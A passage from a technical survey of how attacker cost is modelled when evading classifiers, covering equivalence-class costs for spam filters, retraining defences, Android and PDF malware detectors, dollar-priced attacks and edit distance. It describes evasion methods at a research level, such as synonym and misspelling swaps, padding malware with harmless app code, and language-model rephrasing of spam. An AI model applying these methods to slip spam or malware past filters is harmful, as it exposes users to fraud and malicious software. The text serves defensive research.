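The printed formula fails all three conditions for a metric. By design, it can give a cost of 0 for changing one vector into a different one. It is not symmetric, since going from "money, cash" to "money" costs 2 and going back costs 1. It also violates the triangle inequality. If the class includes "funds", going from "money, cash" to "funds" costs 0, and so does going from "funds" to "money", but going directly from "money, cash" to "money" costs 2. The restricted sum would still give that direct change a cost of 1, so it would not restore the inequality.

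The 2018 paper simulates the attacker with an algorithm that is somewhat stricter than the formula. It compares how many members of a class have been added and deleted, and tries to undo any addition or deletion that isn't matched by its opposite. When "funds" replaces both "money" and "cash", one of the two deletions is unmatched, so the algorithm tries to undo it. Li and Vorobeychik describe the algorithm as a generalisation of Lowd and Meek's search.

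### Words a few letters apart

In mathematics, an equivalence relation has to be transitive: if $a$ is equivalent to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, then $a$ is equivalent to $c$. The words within $k$ letters of a given word do not satisfy this. "Cash" is one letter from "cast", and "cast" is one letter from "cost", but "cash" and "cost" differ in two letters. With $k = 1$, the three words have different classes:

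$$F_{\text{cash}} = \{\text{cash}, \text{cast}\}, \quad F_{\text{cast}} = \{\text{cash}, \text{cast}, \text{cost}\}, \quad F_{\text{cost}} = \{\text{cast}, \text{cost}\}.$$

If the sum covers only changed features, changing "cash" to "cast" costs 0, and so does changing "cast" to "cost", but changing "cash" directly to "cost" costs 2. This violates the triangle inequality. Under the formula as printed, the first step costs 1, because "cost" is absent from both texts but has a newly added neighbour, "cast". The second step costs 0, so the two steps together still cost less than the direct change.

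Such chains are a problem for a defender who wants to sort the vocabulary into separate groups. The defender must either cut the chain, treating "cast" as equivalent to only one of its neighbours, or put "cash" and "cost" in the same group.

Even a one-letter change can alter the meaning. "Now" and "not" differ in one letter, so changing "win money now" to "win money not" has zero cost. A rule that allows more changed letters soon stops describing spelling variants. Taken literally, a two-letter rule lets "win" become "wow", a three-letter rule makes all three-letter words interchangeable, and a four-letter rule does the same for four-letter words, so "free" could replace "cash". Long words are less of a problem. Li and Vorobeychik give "claerance" as a variant of "clearance", and few real words of that length are so close to each other.

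### Simulated attackers

Li and Vorobeychik tested the consequences on three data sets. They trained four kinds of classifier on each: naive Bayes, a small neural network, and two support vector machines, one with a straight boundary and one with a curved boundary. A support vector machine fits the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes.

| Data | Training and test examples | Balance | Features used |
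|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 3,172 and 2,000 | as much spam as legitimate mail | 5 to 1,000, from 3,000 |
| Ling-spam | 1,158 and 289 | five legitimate messages per spam | 5 to 500, from 1,000 |
| UCI internet advertisements | 476 and 119 | four advertisements per other item | 5 to 200, from 200 |

They ranked features by the difference between their frequency in malicious and in harmless examples, and kept the top $n$. A simulated attacker then modified every malicious test example, using a version of Lowd and Meek's search adapted to the new cost. Words counted as equivalent if they differed in at most two letters in the main experiments, and at most three or four in supplementary runs.

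On the Enron data, attacks had much lower costs under the equivalence-based cost than under $L_1$, and the gap grew with the size of the classes. Lower costs let more attackers stay within their budget, so the classifiers' test error rose. In the 2018 paper's comparison of the three letter limits, errors also rose with class size for all four classifiers.

Attack costs are lower partly because the new formula assigns no cost to many changes. The experiments indicate how many of those changes help evade a classifier. They are weaker evidence about spammers, because the largest letter classes allow swaps between unrelated short words, and nobody checked whether the modified feature vectors corresponded to readable email.

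The size of the effect also depends on the budget. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the 2014 paper, thought the new cost barely hurt the classifiers compared with $L_1$ at the same budget. The authors replied that the difference was small in the main experiments, which used small classes, and was usually clearest at a cost budget of 5. The choice of cost function matters most when attackers can make a few changes but not many, because no attack works well under either cost with a much smaller budget, and attacks succeed under both with a large one.

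Without an attacker, a classifier's error usually falls as features are added, until extra features only make it fit accidents in the training data. Li and Vorobeychik also found that under attack, the error tended to reach its minimum with more features. This happened with both cost functions, though substitution could make the rise in error more dramatic.

This was the most disputed finding. A second reviewer saw no shift in most of the plots and questioned whether the claimed trade-off existed. The authors replied that many of the curves are nearly flat around the minimum, and that in those cases they had picked the smallest number of features that reached it. They said the shift was visible by that rule in most plots, "at least to us", but did not claim it was universal. But on a flat curve, a little noise can move the chosen point a long way. The evidence supports the weaker claim that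 dropping features can be harmful when there is an attacker, and gives little reason to trust any particular optimum.

### Why dropping features helps the attacker

Designers drop redundant features because a smaller vocabulary reduces the risk of overfitting. If "money" and "cash" tend to occur in the same kinds of message, adding "cash" to a filter that already uses "money" provides little new information.

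For example, suppose a filter gives "money" a weight of 3 and "cash" a weight of 2, and "win money now" scores 2 above the blocking threshold. Replacing "money" with "cash" lowers the score by only 1, so the filter still blocks the message. If the designers remove "cash" from the vocabulary and leave the other weights unchanged, the same swap lowers the score by 3 and the message gets through. The filter is now easier to evade, though it may be just as accurate on unmodified mail.

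The cost metric can capture this attack only if it includes words that the filter ignores. The swap costs 0 when calculated from the full vocabulary, but 1 when calculated from the smaller filter's own vector. The misspelling "m0ney" also cost 1 when it was missing from the vocabulary.

Larger classes or a smaller vocabulary make it more likely that some dropped word can replace a retained one. The reviewer who doubted the size of the effect thought this was clear without an experiment.

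Other researchers also disagree about whether feature selection makes classifiers easier or harder to evade. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) cites several earlier results in which it made them easier to evade, and attributes this to selection methods that do not take the attacker into account. *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) argues that selection can mitigate evasion. It compares models with different numbers of features by the average size of the smallest normalised change that evades them. This measures how much an attacker has to change the retained features, but not whether a dropped word can replace a retained one, so the two positions are partly about different attacks.

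### Building the cost into a defence

The most direct way to use equivalence classes is to change the features. Equivalence-based classification divides the vocabulary into classes and gives the classifier one meta-feature per class. The meta-feature is 1 if any member of the class is in the message when features are binary, and the members' total frequency when features are word counts. If "money", "cash" and "m0ney" share a class, then "win money now", "win cash now" and "win m0ney now" all produce the same vector, so these swaps cannot change the classifier's decision. Later work on neural networks applied a similar idea to the encoding of synonyms.

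When equivalent words share a feature, the filter can no longer learn from differences within a class. If "cash" were common in legitimate receipts and "m0ney" occurred only in spam, the shared feature would hide that difference. Graham's figures for "Viagra" and "V1agra" show how informative a misspelling can be. The method also needs non-overlapping classes, which rules based on how many letters differ do not produce.

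Li and Vorobeychik compared their method with two earlier ones that model spam filtering as a game, using cost budgets of 5 and 20. On the Enron data, their method often had clearly lower error than both. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, although even the ordinary support vector machine had a fairly low error rate there. They presented the method as a simple heuristic and also offered a more general method.

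The general method treats filtering as a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the others respond. The defender picks a linear classifier with weights $w$. Each attacker $i$, who would ideally send $x_i$, responds with the message $O(w, x_i)$, which is the cheapest evasion within the budget, or $x_i$ itself if there is none. The defender wants the weights that work best after these responses:

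$$\min_w \sum_{\text{harmless } i} \ell\big(f_w(x_i), -1\big) + \sum_{\text{malicious } i} \ell\big(f_w(O(w,x_i)), +1\big) + \delta \|w\|_1.$$

Here $f_w$ is the classifier's score, $-1$ and $+1$ are the harmless and malicious labels, and $\ell$ is a penalty for scores on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The last term penalises large weights and makes many weights exactly zero, which drops the corresponding features. A single calculation therefore determines how many features to keep while accounting for the attackers' responses.

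The cost function enters only through $O$. Li and Vorobeychik wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program reads costs from a table with one entry for each pair of attacker and possible attack. The table can hold $L_1$ costs, equivalence-based costs or any others without changes to the rest of the method. The irregularities of the equivalence-based formula don't matter here, because the program doesn't require symmetry or the triangle inequality.

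The program is difficult to solve because, written out in full, it needs on the order of $m \cdot 2^n$ constraints for $m$ malicious messages and $n$ features, or about 100 billion for 100 messages and 30 features. Li and Vorobeychik therefore grouped the malicious messages into 100 clusters and used each cluster's mean to represent its members. They also started with a few attacks and added new ones only as the attackers found them. The clustering used $L_2$ distance, so it treated "win money now" and "win cash now" as different messages even when the attackers' cost function treated them as equivalent.

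In their tests, this method had lower error than every alternative on all three data sets. When attackers had more queries, the solutions kept more non-zero weights, at least on Ling-spam, where the paper reports the trend in detail. This trend fits the earlier finding about feature reduction and is easier to interpret than a minimum on a flat curve.

Even with these shortcuts, the method could handle only small vocabularies. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, put the limit at 10 to 30 features, and the 2018 paper speaks of dozens. Both papers therefore propose a simpler method:

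1. Train a classifier on the available data.
2. For each malicious example, find the attacker's best modification against that classifier.
3. Add every new modification to the training data, labelled malicious.
4. Repeat until no new modifications appear.

Retraining usually took 5 to 20 rounds. It works with any learning algorithm and with thousands of features. It could be compared with the game method on Enron data with 30 binary features, where it did almost as well and ran much faster. Other Enron experiments used 2,000 features.

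Retraining also gives an upper bound on the smallest loss the defender could achieve against the attackers. When the procedure stops, the training data include every attacker's best response to the current classifier, so the training loss includes the loss from all those responses, and possibly more. Minimising the training loss therefore minimises this upper bound.

The guarantee requires that there is only one best response and that the simulated attacker always finds it. Zero-cost swaps make a single best response hard to guarantee. If "win cash now" and "win funds now" both evade the filter at zero cost, training on the first does not ensure that the filter will catch the second. For the attacker who weighs cost against looking harmless, the 2018 paper also assumes that only an unchanged message has zero cost. The equivalence-based cost violates this assumption.

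Li and colleagues tested the combination anyway. In one experiment on Enron data, the attacker used the equivalence-based cost while the defender trained against an attacker whose cost grows exponentially with distance from the original. They report that retraining remained effective despite this mismatch, which complicates the 2014 argument. An incorrect cost can badly underestimate what an attacker can do to an unprotected filter, but a defender who retrains may not need the correct one. All the attackers in this comparison were simulated, though the 2016 paper also used a model of how human subjects evade a filter.

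### What a free swap leaves out

The equivalence-based cost treats each pair of words as either equivalent or not. If "money" and "cash" are in the same class, swapping them has zero cost; otherwise, the swap has the same cost as any other replacement. The metric has no intermediate value for words that are close but not the same, such as "link" and "website". Weights don't help, because they are multiplied by zero when the words are in the same class. A graded version could assign each pair its own cost, but someone would have to supply those values.

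The classes also group words regardless of context. WordNet lists "nexus" as a synonym of "link" because the two share a sense, but "nexus" can't replace "link" in an email that asks people to click one. "Passing" can replace "loss" when someone has died, but not when someone has lost weight. The 2007 program tried to identify the intended sense before choosing a synonym, and still made these mistakes. The formula doesn't take the sentence as input, so it would treat every use of a word alike.

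The formula also does not accumulate small losses. One awkward synonym may be harmless, while thirty in a short message make it ridiculous, but the total is zero in both cases. One of the NeurIPS reviewers argued that heavily substituted spam must eventually stop convincing anyone, and asked whether a non-linear cost or a threshold could express this. The authors answered that careful definitions of the classes should deal with it, and that they had introduced the cost budget for exactly this reason. They considered the right size of the budget an open question. But a zero-cost swap uses none of the budget, so no budget, however small, limits the number of these swaps.

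Preserving the meaning may not be enough for the spammer. Graham suspected that people who answer spam need capital letters and exclamation marks, and that a message in more neutral language would sell less even if it made the same offer.

Attackers can also rephrase whole sentences instead of swapping single words. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* (Josten and Weis, 2024) compared the two approaches on messages that SpamAssassin had correctly blocked. For the word swaps, Josten and Weis collected more than 750 words typical of spam and had a language model suggest a milder alternative for each. The swaps got 6 of 1,457 messages past the filter, and none of a second set of 189 messages with most of the headers removed. For the rephrasing, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the body of each message, except for some that it refused to process.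 The success rates were 9.4% with the original headers and 73.7% with the reduced ones.

The substitution results are much weaker than those of 2007, perhaps because the word list was fixed in advance, while Karlberger and colleagues chose words by their scores in a trained filter. The messages were almost 20 years old, and Josten and Weis were unsure how far that explained the success of the rephrased versions. Still, substitution, which the equivalence-based cost describes best, was far less effective than rephrasing. For a rephrased message, the formula would assign a lower cost to changing the few words that happened to have a listed substitute and the full cost to every other change.

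## Costs for binary features of programs, 2013 to 2026

Readers can usually understand a clumsily reworded email, but a single wrong change can stop a program from working. Many other changes have no effect on what the program does. A useful cost has to distinguish between these two kinds of change, and a count of changed features can't.

*Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) uses DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. For each app, DREBIN records which of 545,333 binary features are present. The average app has 48. Software extracts the features without running the app. Some come from the manifest, a file in which the app declares its components and requests permissions, such as access to the camera. Others, such as network addresses and calls to sensitive system functions,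 come from the code.

Detectors of malicious PDF files can use similar features. A PDF file contains a tree of objects, such as pages and scripts. A binary feature can record whether the tree includes a particular path, such as one to a script.

Suppose a malicious app secretly sends expensive text messages. The table shows four changes its author might make.

| Change | Features changed | Effect on the app |
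|---|---|---|
| request a calendar permission and never use it | 1 | none |
| remove the call that sends the messages | 1 | it stops sending them |
| replace that call with an equivalent one | 2 | none |
| include a harmless library with 40 new features | 40 | a larger file |

Under the Hamming distance, an attacker with a cost budget of 1 can afford to break the app but not to include the library.

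### Additions only

The simplest fix is to assign different costs to adding and removing a feature, which Lowd and Meek's weights already allow when features are binary. If every removal has an infinite cost, the attacker can only add features, as in Dalvi and colleagues' Add Words scenario. Biggio and colleagues applied this rule to PDF files in a 2013 attack, though their features were keyword counts rather than binary.

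Grosse and colleagues further restricted their simulated attacker to adding at most 20 features, a cap on the $L_1$ cost. The attacker could add only manifest features, because each takes one extra line and leaves the code unchanged. They chose 20 because the average malicious app in their data has 62 features and three quarters of malicious apps have no more than 83, so an average app with 20 additions still has an unremarkable number.

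The attack disguised between 35% and 84% of the malicious apps that the networks had previously caught, depending on the network. The average number of added features ranged from 10.5 to 17.8. The three networks that were hardest to fool all had averages above 17, close to the cap, so a higher cap would probably have let more apps through.

How easily an attacker could change the features also mattered for the defence. When Grosse and colleagues trained a detector on manifest features alone, the attack's success rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%. The attacker could add each of these features with a line of text.

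Pierazzi and colleagues pointed out a weakness in assigning such additions almost no cost. A defender can scan an app for permissions that its code never uses and delete them before classification. Adding those permissions then does not help the attacker, but a per-feature cost does not reflect this.

### Exact minimum costs for tree ensembles

Kantchelian and colleagues calculated the exact minimum cost of evading ensembles of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single features and ends at a leaf, which holds a number. The ensemble adds the numbers from its trees and classifies the input by the sign of the total.

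Changing one feature can alter the answers in many trees at once, or in none, so the attacker cannot simply add up separate effects as with a linear filter. Even deciding whether any input at all receives a given label is NP-complete. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore wrote the task as a mixed-integer linear program, the kind of problem that Li and Vorobeychik used for their defence:

- One variable for each distinct question records its answer.
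- One variable for each leaf records whether the input ends there.
- Constraints keep the answers and leaves consistent, and require the total to change sign.
- The objective is the cost, written as a weighted sum of the answers.

Each binary feature needs only one question, so the program can give every feature its own weight. It can also include rules about which features may occur together, such as a rule that exactly one feature in a group must be present.

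Kantchelian and colleagues tested seven classifiers that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. They measured how far 100 images had to change, under each of the four norms, to be misclassified. The two tree ensembles were the least robust under all four.

The choice of norm did matter after the researchers tried to strengthen one of the ensembles by retraining it on images in which an attacker had altered up to 28 of the 784 pixels. The retrained ensemble was harder to evade under $L_0$ than any of the original seven classifiers, but easier to evade under the other three norms than before the retraining. An attacker now had to change more pixels, but could succeed with a smaller total change in brightness.

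The evidence is stronger for the losses than for the gain. The solver had not finished on the retrained ensemble after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues reported the smallest evasive change it had found within an hour. The true minimum cannot be larger, so exact figures would show losses at least as large and possibly a smaller gain under $L_0$.

$L_0$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ rank changes to binary features identically, so switching between these norms, with the budget adjusted to match, could not change whether a detector that uses app permissions withstands an attacker. Weighting the changes differently could. For example, a detector may withstand an attacker when every change has a cost of 1, but fail when adding features has a cost near 0.

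### Features that an attack has to preserve

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tests whether training a detector against changes to feature vectors protects it from changes to real files. The main detector, SL2013, is a support vector machine with 6,087 binary features, each recording whether a particular path is present in a PDF file's object tree. The attacks on real files came from EvadeML, a program that alters malicious PDF files and checks each version in a sandbox, an isolated system for observing what a file does when opened. An attack succeeds only if the altered file evades the detector and remains malicious.

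To strengthen the detector, Tong and colleagues used a version of the retraining method that Li, Vorobeychik and Chen had proposed in 2016. In some runs, the training attacks were working PDF files from EvadeML. In others, they were feature vectors $x$ that minimised

$$f(x) + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i\,|x_i - x^A_i|,$$

where $f$ is the detector's maliciousness score and $\lambda$ sets how much the simulated attacker cares about the cost. The table shows the share of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML then failed to find an evasion.

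| Training | EvadeML failed |
|---|---|
| no retraining | 16% |
| working PDF files | 96% |
| feature vectors, equal weights | 60% |
| feature vectors, weights from frequencies | 10% |
| feature vectors, conserved features fixed | 87% |
| same, plus vectors mixing malicious and harmless files | 94% |

Retraining with an equal-weight $L_1$ cost helped, but much less than retraining on working files. Tong and colleagues suggested two reasons. Some simulated vectors may describe files that have lost their malicious function, and the search may miss realistic attacks because unrealistic ones score better under the formula.

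The frequency weights were meant to make the cost of each change more realistic. A feature at least as common in malicious files as in harmless ones had a weight of 0.5, since changing it seemed likely to damage the attack, and any other feature had a weight of 0.05. The retrained detector was slightly worse than the original. However, every weight was at least ten times the one used in the run that reached 60%, so the simulated attacker was also much less willing to make changes. The result shows that plausible weights can fail, but it does not isolate the effect of weighting by frequency.

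The more successful repair relied on conserved features, which an attacker cannot change without destroying the malicious behaviour. To find them, Tong and colleagues deleted each object in turn from a malicious file and ran the result in the sandbox. If the malicious behaviour disappeared, they also tried replacing the object with a harmless one. They counted the object's path as conserved for that file if the behaviour survived neither change.

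Some malicious files needed a path that others did not, so Tong and colleagues combined the results from 40 files into one list. They dropped a path if the files that could do without it outnumbered those that needed it by at least three to one. Eight of the 6,087 features remained, most of them paths to scripts or to actions that run when the file opens. During retraining, the simulated attacker could not change these eight, which amounts to an infinite cost for adding or removing them. All other changes kept their earlier costs.

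Frequencies in the training data are not enough to derive this list. For example, two paths below the same script object always occurred together in the data, but only one was conserved. EvadeML sometimes deleted the other, and the file's attack still worked.

A detector that used only the eight conserved features resisted EvadeML every time, but it was worse at ordinary detection. Its AUC, the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, was just under 95%, compared with more than 99% for the retrained detectors. Conserved features therefore worked better as a limit on the simulated attacker than as the detector's only features.

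A later version of the paper added three detectors and several other attacks on real files. Ordinary feature-space retraining was already effective for detectors based on a file's content and metadata. Detectors retrained on EvadeML's files were fragile against the other attacks, while those retrained on feature vectors with conserved features fixed remained robust. The 96% in the table therefore partly reflects training and testing with the same attack program.

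Tong and colleagues also objected to restricting attacks to apparently harmless changes, as Grosse and colleagues had done. A successful restricted attack shows that the detector is vulnerable, but a failed one is little evidence that a defence works, because an attacker with more options may still succeed. They added that even a change that looks harmless needs checking in a sandbox.

### When two programs do the same thing

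Li and Vorobeychik's equivalence-based cost is low for swaps such as "cat file1 > file2" for "cp file1 file2", but someone must first decide which pieces of code are equivalent.

No general procedure can decide whether any two programs are equivalent. For any program $P$, we can build a program A that runs $P$ with all its effects suppressed and then deletes a file, and a program B that runs forever and does nothing. A and B behave identically if $P$ never finishes, because A never reaches the deletion, and differently if $P$ does finish. A procedure that could decide whether any two programs are equivalent could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

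It is still easy to show that some changes, such as renaming a variable consistently, do not affect what a program computes. For harder cases, Pierazzi and colleagues rely on their test suite, which can prove that two programs differ but not that they always agree.

Whether the two copying commands count as equivalent depends on the tests. If "file1" is an executable program and "file2" does not exist yet, "cp" normally makes an executable copy, while "cat" creates a file with the same contents that the system won't run directly. Comparing the contents of the copies won't reveal this difference, but trying to run them will. An attacker can therefore treat the commands as equivalent when only moving data, but not when installing a program.

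Running malware in a sandbox can show whether an edit has changed its behaviour, but only for what happens during that run. If the malware waits for a certain date, its harmful code may stay inactive throughout the test, in which case the test won't show whether the edit has damaged that code.

Grouping equivalent features is not enough to make a detector robust. SL2013's successor, Hidost, merges paths with the same or similar meanings and uses 961 features. Tong and colleagues found that EvadeML failed against Hidost in 2% of cases, compared with 16% for SL2013. Merging paths defeats swaps within a group, but EvadeML can also insert and delete objects from other groups.

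### Constraints in place of a distance

Pierazzi and colleagues removed the distance from the attacker's problem altogether. If $z$ is the original program, $T$ a sequence of changes and $f$ the detector's score, the attacker solves

$$\min_T \; f(\varphi(T(z)))$$

subject to four conditions:

- $T$ uses only changes that the attacker can actually make.
- The altered program behaves like the original on all the chosen tests.
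- It looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It survives preprocessing, such as the removal of unused code, without change.

Adding an unused permission may have zero cost, but it violates the last condition if the defender deletes unused permissions before classification.

The formulation also explains why the number of changed features can overstate the attacker's work. Adding one call may also require adding its parameters and the components it depends on, and each of these can change further features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write the new vector as $x^A + \delta + \eta$, where $\delta$ is the intended change and $\eta$ contains the side effects. One edit can therefore add 1 or 30 to the Hamming distance, depending on its side effects.

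Feature vectors are still useful for ruling out attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack can exist only if an attack on the feature vector can succeed while obeying every limit the real constraints impose on features. If a search of the feature space proves that no such attack exists, the program is safe from attacks of that kind. This works for limits that follow from how programs work, but not for an arbitrary cap of 20 features, because a real attacker can exceed it.

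The researchers tested the approach on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They attacked two detectors that use DREBIN's features: an ordinary linear support vector machine and Sec-SVM, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attack added parts of harmless apps to malicious ones without changing their original behaviour. Every malicious app that the researchers' software could modify without an error evaded both detectors, and the attack usually took less than 100 seconds per app.

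Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, over 50 on average, so a cap of 20 would have made it look much safer than it was. The extra changes had little practical effect, since summary statistics for the altered apps were similar for both detectors and mostly within the normal range for harmless apps. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that measuring the attacker's effort with an $L$-norm had overestimated Sec-SVM's protection.

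Their evidence for plausibility is weaker. They argued that the apps were plausible because nearly all the added code came from real apps. They also checked that the apps installed and started on an emulator, but no human analysts inspected them.

By then, other studies of attacks on software had also stopped using a small distance as evidence of preserved function. Pierazzi and colleagues compared eleven attacks, including their own. The image and audio attacks preserved the original's meaning by limiting the size of the change, but none of the seven attacks on programs and documents did so. Three of the seven ran the altered file to check its behaviour, and four relied on kinds of changes that should preserve that behaviour. Still, Pierazzi and colleagues noted that many papers on malware evasion worked only in the feature space. *CaFA* still addressed the same problem for tabular data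 in 2025.

Constraints separate permitted changes from forbidden ones but don't rank the permitted ones. If two altered apps satisfy all four conditions, the formulation doesn't distinguish between them, even if one took a minute to make and the other a month. That difference would matter to an attacker with limited resources.

### Costs in money

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, measured cost in dollars. They studied tabular data, in which each column has its own meaning, such as the type of payment card or the applicant's income. They argued that for such data, the attacker's expense matters more than similarity to the original. None of their three data sets contains programs, but the framework applies to any change that has a price.

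In their fraud example, they priced changing the type of device at \$0.10, the email domain at \$0.20 and the type of payment card at \$20. Changing both the device and the email domain costs \$0.30, far less than changing the card type alone, but a count of changed columns would rank it as more expensive because it alters two columns instead of one.

Binary encoding introduces another distortion when each device type has its own feature, because switching from one type to another changes two features, just as replacing "money" with "cash" does in a bag of words. Kireev and colleagues therefore multiply the $L_1$ difference by one half before applying the price.

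Prices need not rise in proportion to the change. One of the other data sets concerns loan applications, and Kireev and colleagues modelled an applicant who pays someone with a perfect credit score to share a credit account. They assumed that each such arrangement costs \$10,000 and halves the gap between the applicant's score $x$ and the maximum of 1. Reaching a score of $x'$ then costs

$$c(x, x') = 10{,}000 \cdot \log_2 \frac{1-x}{1-x'}$$

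dollars. Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs \$10,000, and so does raising one from 0.9 to 0.95, although the second increase is only a fifth as large.

A price in dollars can also be compared with what the attacker stands to gain. Kireev and colleagues define the utility of an attack as the gain minus the cost. For a fraudulent payment of \$15, changing the device and email domain would leave a profit of \$14.70, while changing the card type would lead to a loss of \$5. In effect, each attack has its own cost budget, which depends on what it would earn. None of the eight earlier approaches in their comparison table considered the attacker's gain. Three used distances, three set separate limits for each feature, and two based costs on feature importance.

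On the loan data, training against attackers with one fixed budget gave little protection from attackers who sought profit, and in one setting it increased their average profit. Training with a separate budget for each application worked against both kinds of attacker. The fixed budgets may have failed because the whole loan counted as the attacker's gain, so a profitable attack could cost far more than \$10,000, the largest fixed budget in training.

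The prices are the researchers' own estimates, some based on darknet markets at the time. Kireev and colleagues argue that a defender doesn't need exact prices, because a detector that withstands attackers with low costs also withstands attackers with higher ones. But assuming very low costs can make the detector less accurate. In the fraud experiment, training against a fixed budget of \$30 reduced accuracy so much that the defender would have done better to ignore every feature the attacker could change.

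## Spelling variants and edit distance, 2016 to 2026

Li and Vorobeychik used simulated attackers to support assigning a lower cost to substitutes. In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion* (2016), Ke, Li and Vorobeychik paid people to play the attacker and scored them with either the $L_1$ cost or the equivalence-based cost.

They recruited 265 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants completed 482 tasks, at most two each. In each task, a participant saw one of ten spam or phishing emails and had 20 attempts to rewrite it so that it would get past a naive Bayes filter while staying close to the original. In some tasks, chosen at random, the software reversed the filter's decision 10% of the time. A blocked email scored zero, and an accepted email with cost $c$ scored

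$$100 \cdot e^{-1.5c}.$$

The software picked the cost function at random for each task. A word's equivalence class contained its WordNet synonyms and any word that differed from it by one or two characters. Participants saw their score after every attempt but not how it was calculated. They earned \$1 plus four cents for each point of their best score.

| Cost function | Average score, no noise | Average score, 10% noise |
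|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 24.02 | 19.98 |
| Equivalence-based | 30.06 | 20.58 |

These averages come from scores that Ke and colleagues rescaled to run from 10 to 100 within each task. Without noise, participants scored 25% higher under the equivalence-based cost. With noise, the difference was 3% and not statistically significant.

The 25% is hard to interpret because the two rules give the same email different scores. Suppose a participant changes only "money" to "cash", and both words are features. The $L_1$ cost is 2, which gives a score of 5, while the equivalence-based cost is 0, which gives 100. The real gap must have been smaller. The paper's sample screen shows a score of 57, which implies a cost of about 0.37, so the software presumably scaled the costs first. Participants could still have behaved identically under both rules and scored higher under one of them. Scoring every submission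 under both rules would have shown how much of the difference came from the scoring alone.

The participants' actual edits are more informative. Synonyms made up less than 3% of all edits, and character substitutions made up more than 45%. The second figure includes some word replacements, since replacing one short word with another may change only two letters. However, more than 22% of the two-character substitutions produced strings that are not in the dictionary, which Ke and colleagues took to be deliberate misspellings. Substitutions of all kinds made up 47% of edits when the filter was noisy and 52% when it was not, which may explain why the discount for them made so little difference with the noisy filter.

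Ke and colleagues could not recruit enough real spammers, so they used other people as a stand-in. Nobody had to answer the rewritten emails, so participants lost nothing by misspelling half the words. A spammer who needs replies might be more careful. The experiment also supports the earlier warning about dropping features, because participants had more trouble with emails in which the filter used a larger share of the words. But there were only ten emails, so other differences between them could explain this.

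### Counting single-character edits

A word-based cost treats a misspelling as a new word. Character-level edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance, avoids this by counting insertions, deletions and replacements of single characters.

To calculate it, let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ characters of one string and the first $j$ characters of the other. Turning $i$ characters into nothing takes $i$ deletions, so $D(i,0)=i$, and in the same way $D(0,j)=j$. The other values follow from

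$$D(i,j) = \begin{cases} D(i-1,j-1) & \text{if the last characters agree,} \\ 1 + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The three terms in the minimum stand for a deletion, an insertion and a replacement. Li and Vorobeychik's example of a misspelling, "claerance" for "clearance", differs from the correct word only within the first four letters:

| | (nothing) | c | cl | cla | clae |
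|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| cl | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| cle | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| clea | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives a distance of 2, and the shared ending "rance" adds nothing to it. A typist would call this one mistake, because two neighbouring letters are swapped. Some versions of edit distance therefore count a transposition as a single edit. They add a fourth option, $1 + D(i-2,j-2)$, whenever the two prefixes end in the same two characters in opposite order. Here this gives $1 + D(2,2) = 1$.

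Whether a transposition counts as one edit or two can affect the outcome of an experiment. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, limited their simulated attacker to an edit distance of 30 and counted a transposition as 2. The word-based classifier treated almost every misspelling alike, as an unknown word, but transpositions worked less well than the other edits because the attacker reached the limit after changing half as many words. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024), a study of detectors for machine-generated text, lists transposition as a fourth kind of typing error beside insertion, deletion and substitution, and limits the attacker to one edit per word.

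The table compares both versions with the bag-of-words cost, on the assumption that the vocabulary contains every word, misspelling and fragment.

| Change | Edit distance | With transpositions | $L_1$, binary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| clearance → claerance | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| money → m0ney | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| money → mo ney | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| money → cash | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| now → not | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Under the bag-of-words cost, "m0ney" and "cash" are equally far from "money". Edit distance puts "m0ney" much closer, but it also gives "cash" the largest distance in the table, so the equivalence-based cost is still needed for an attacker who rewords the message.

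Gao and colleagues chose edit distance because the $L$-norms make sense for pixels but not for text. They acknowledged that a low edit distance does not guarantee a coherent sentence, but argued that people can read text with a few typos. They cited psychological research in which transposed letters slowed readers by only about 11%.

That argument is weakest for short words, which were also a problem for equivalence classes based on changed letters. "Win money not" is one edit from "win money now", as is "win m0ney now". Of the 75 ways to replace one letter in "now", at least 14 produce a common English word, including "how", "low", "new" and "not". Gao and colleagues considered such collisions with real words improbable because there are about 8 billion strings of seven letters and dictionaries often hold no more than 50,000 words, but that calculation applies to long words.

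Dividing by length does not help. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) turns edit distance into a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}.$$

For a message of 13 characters, one edit gives a score of 0.92 whether it produces "m0ney" or "not". The paper notes that the measure ignores what words mean and recommends it for changes that rely on resemblance, such as "ca||" for "call".

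### How a character looks

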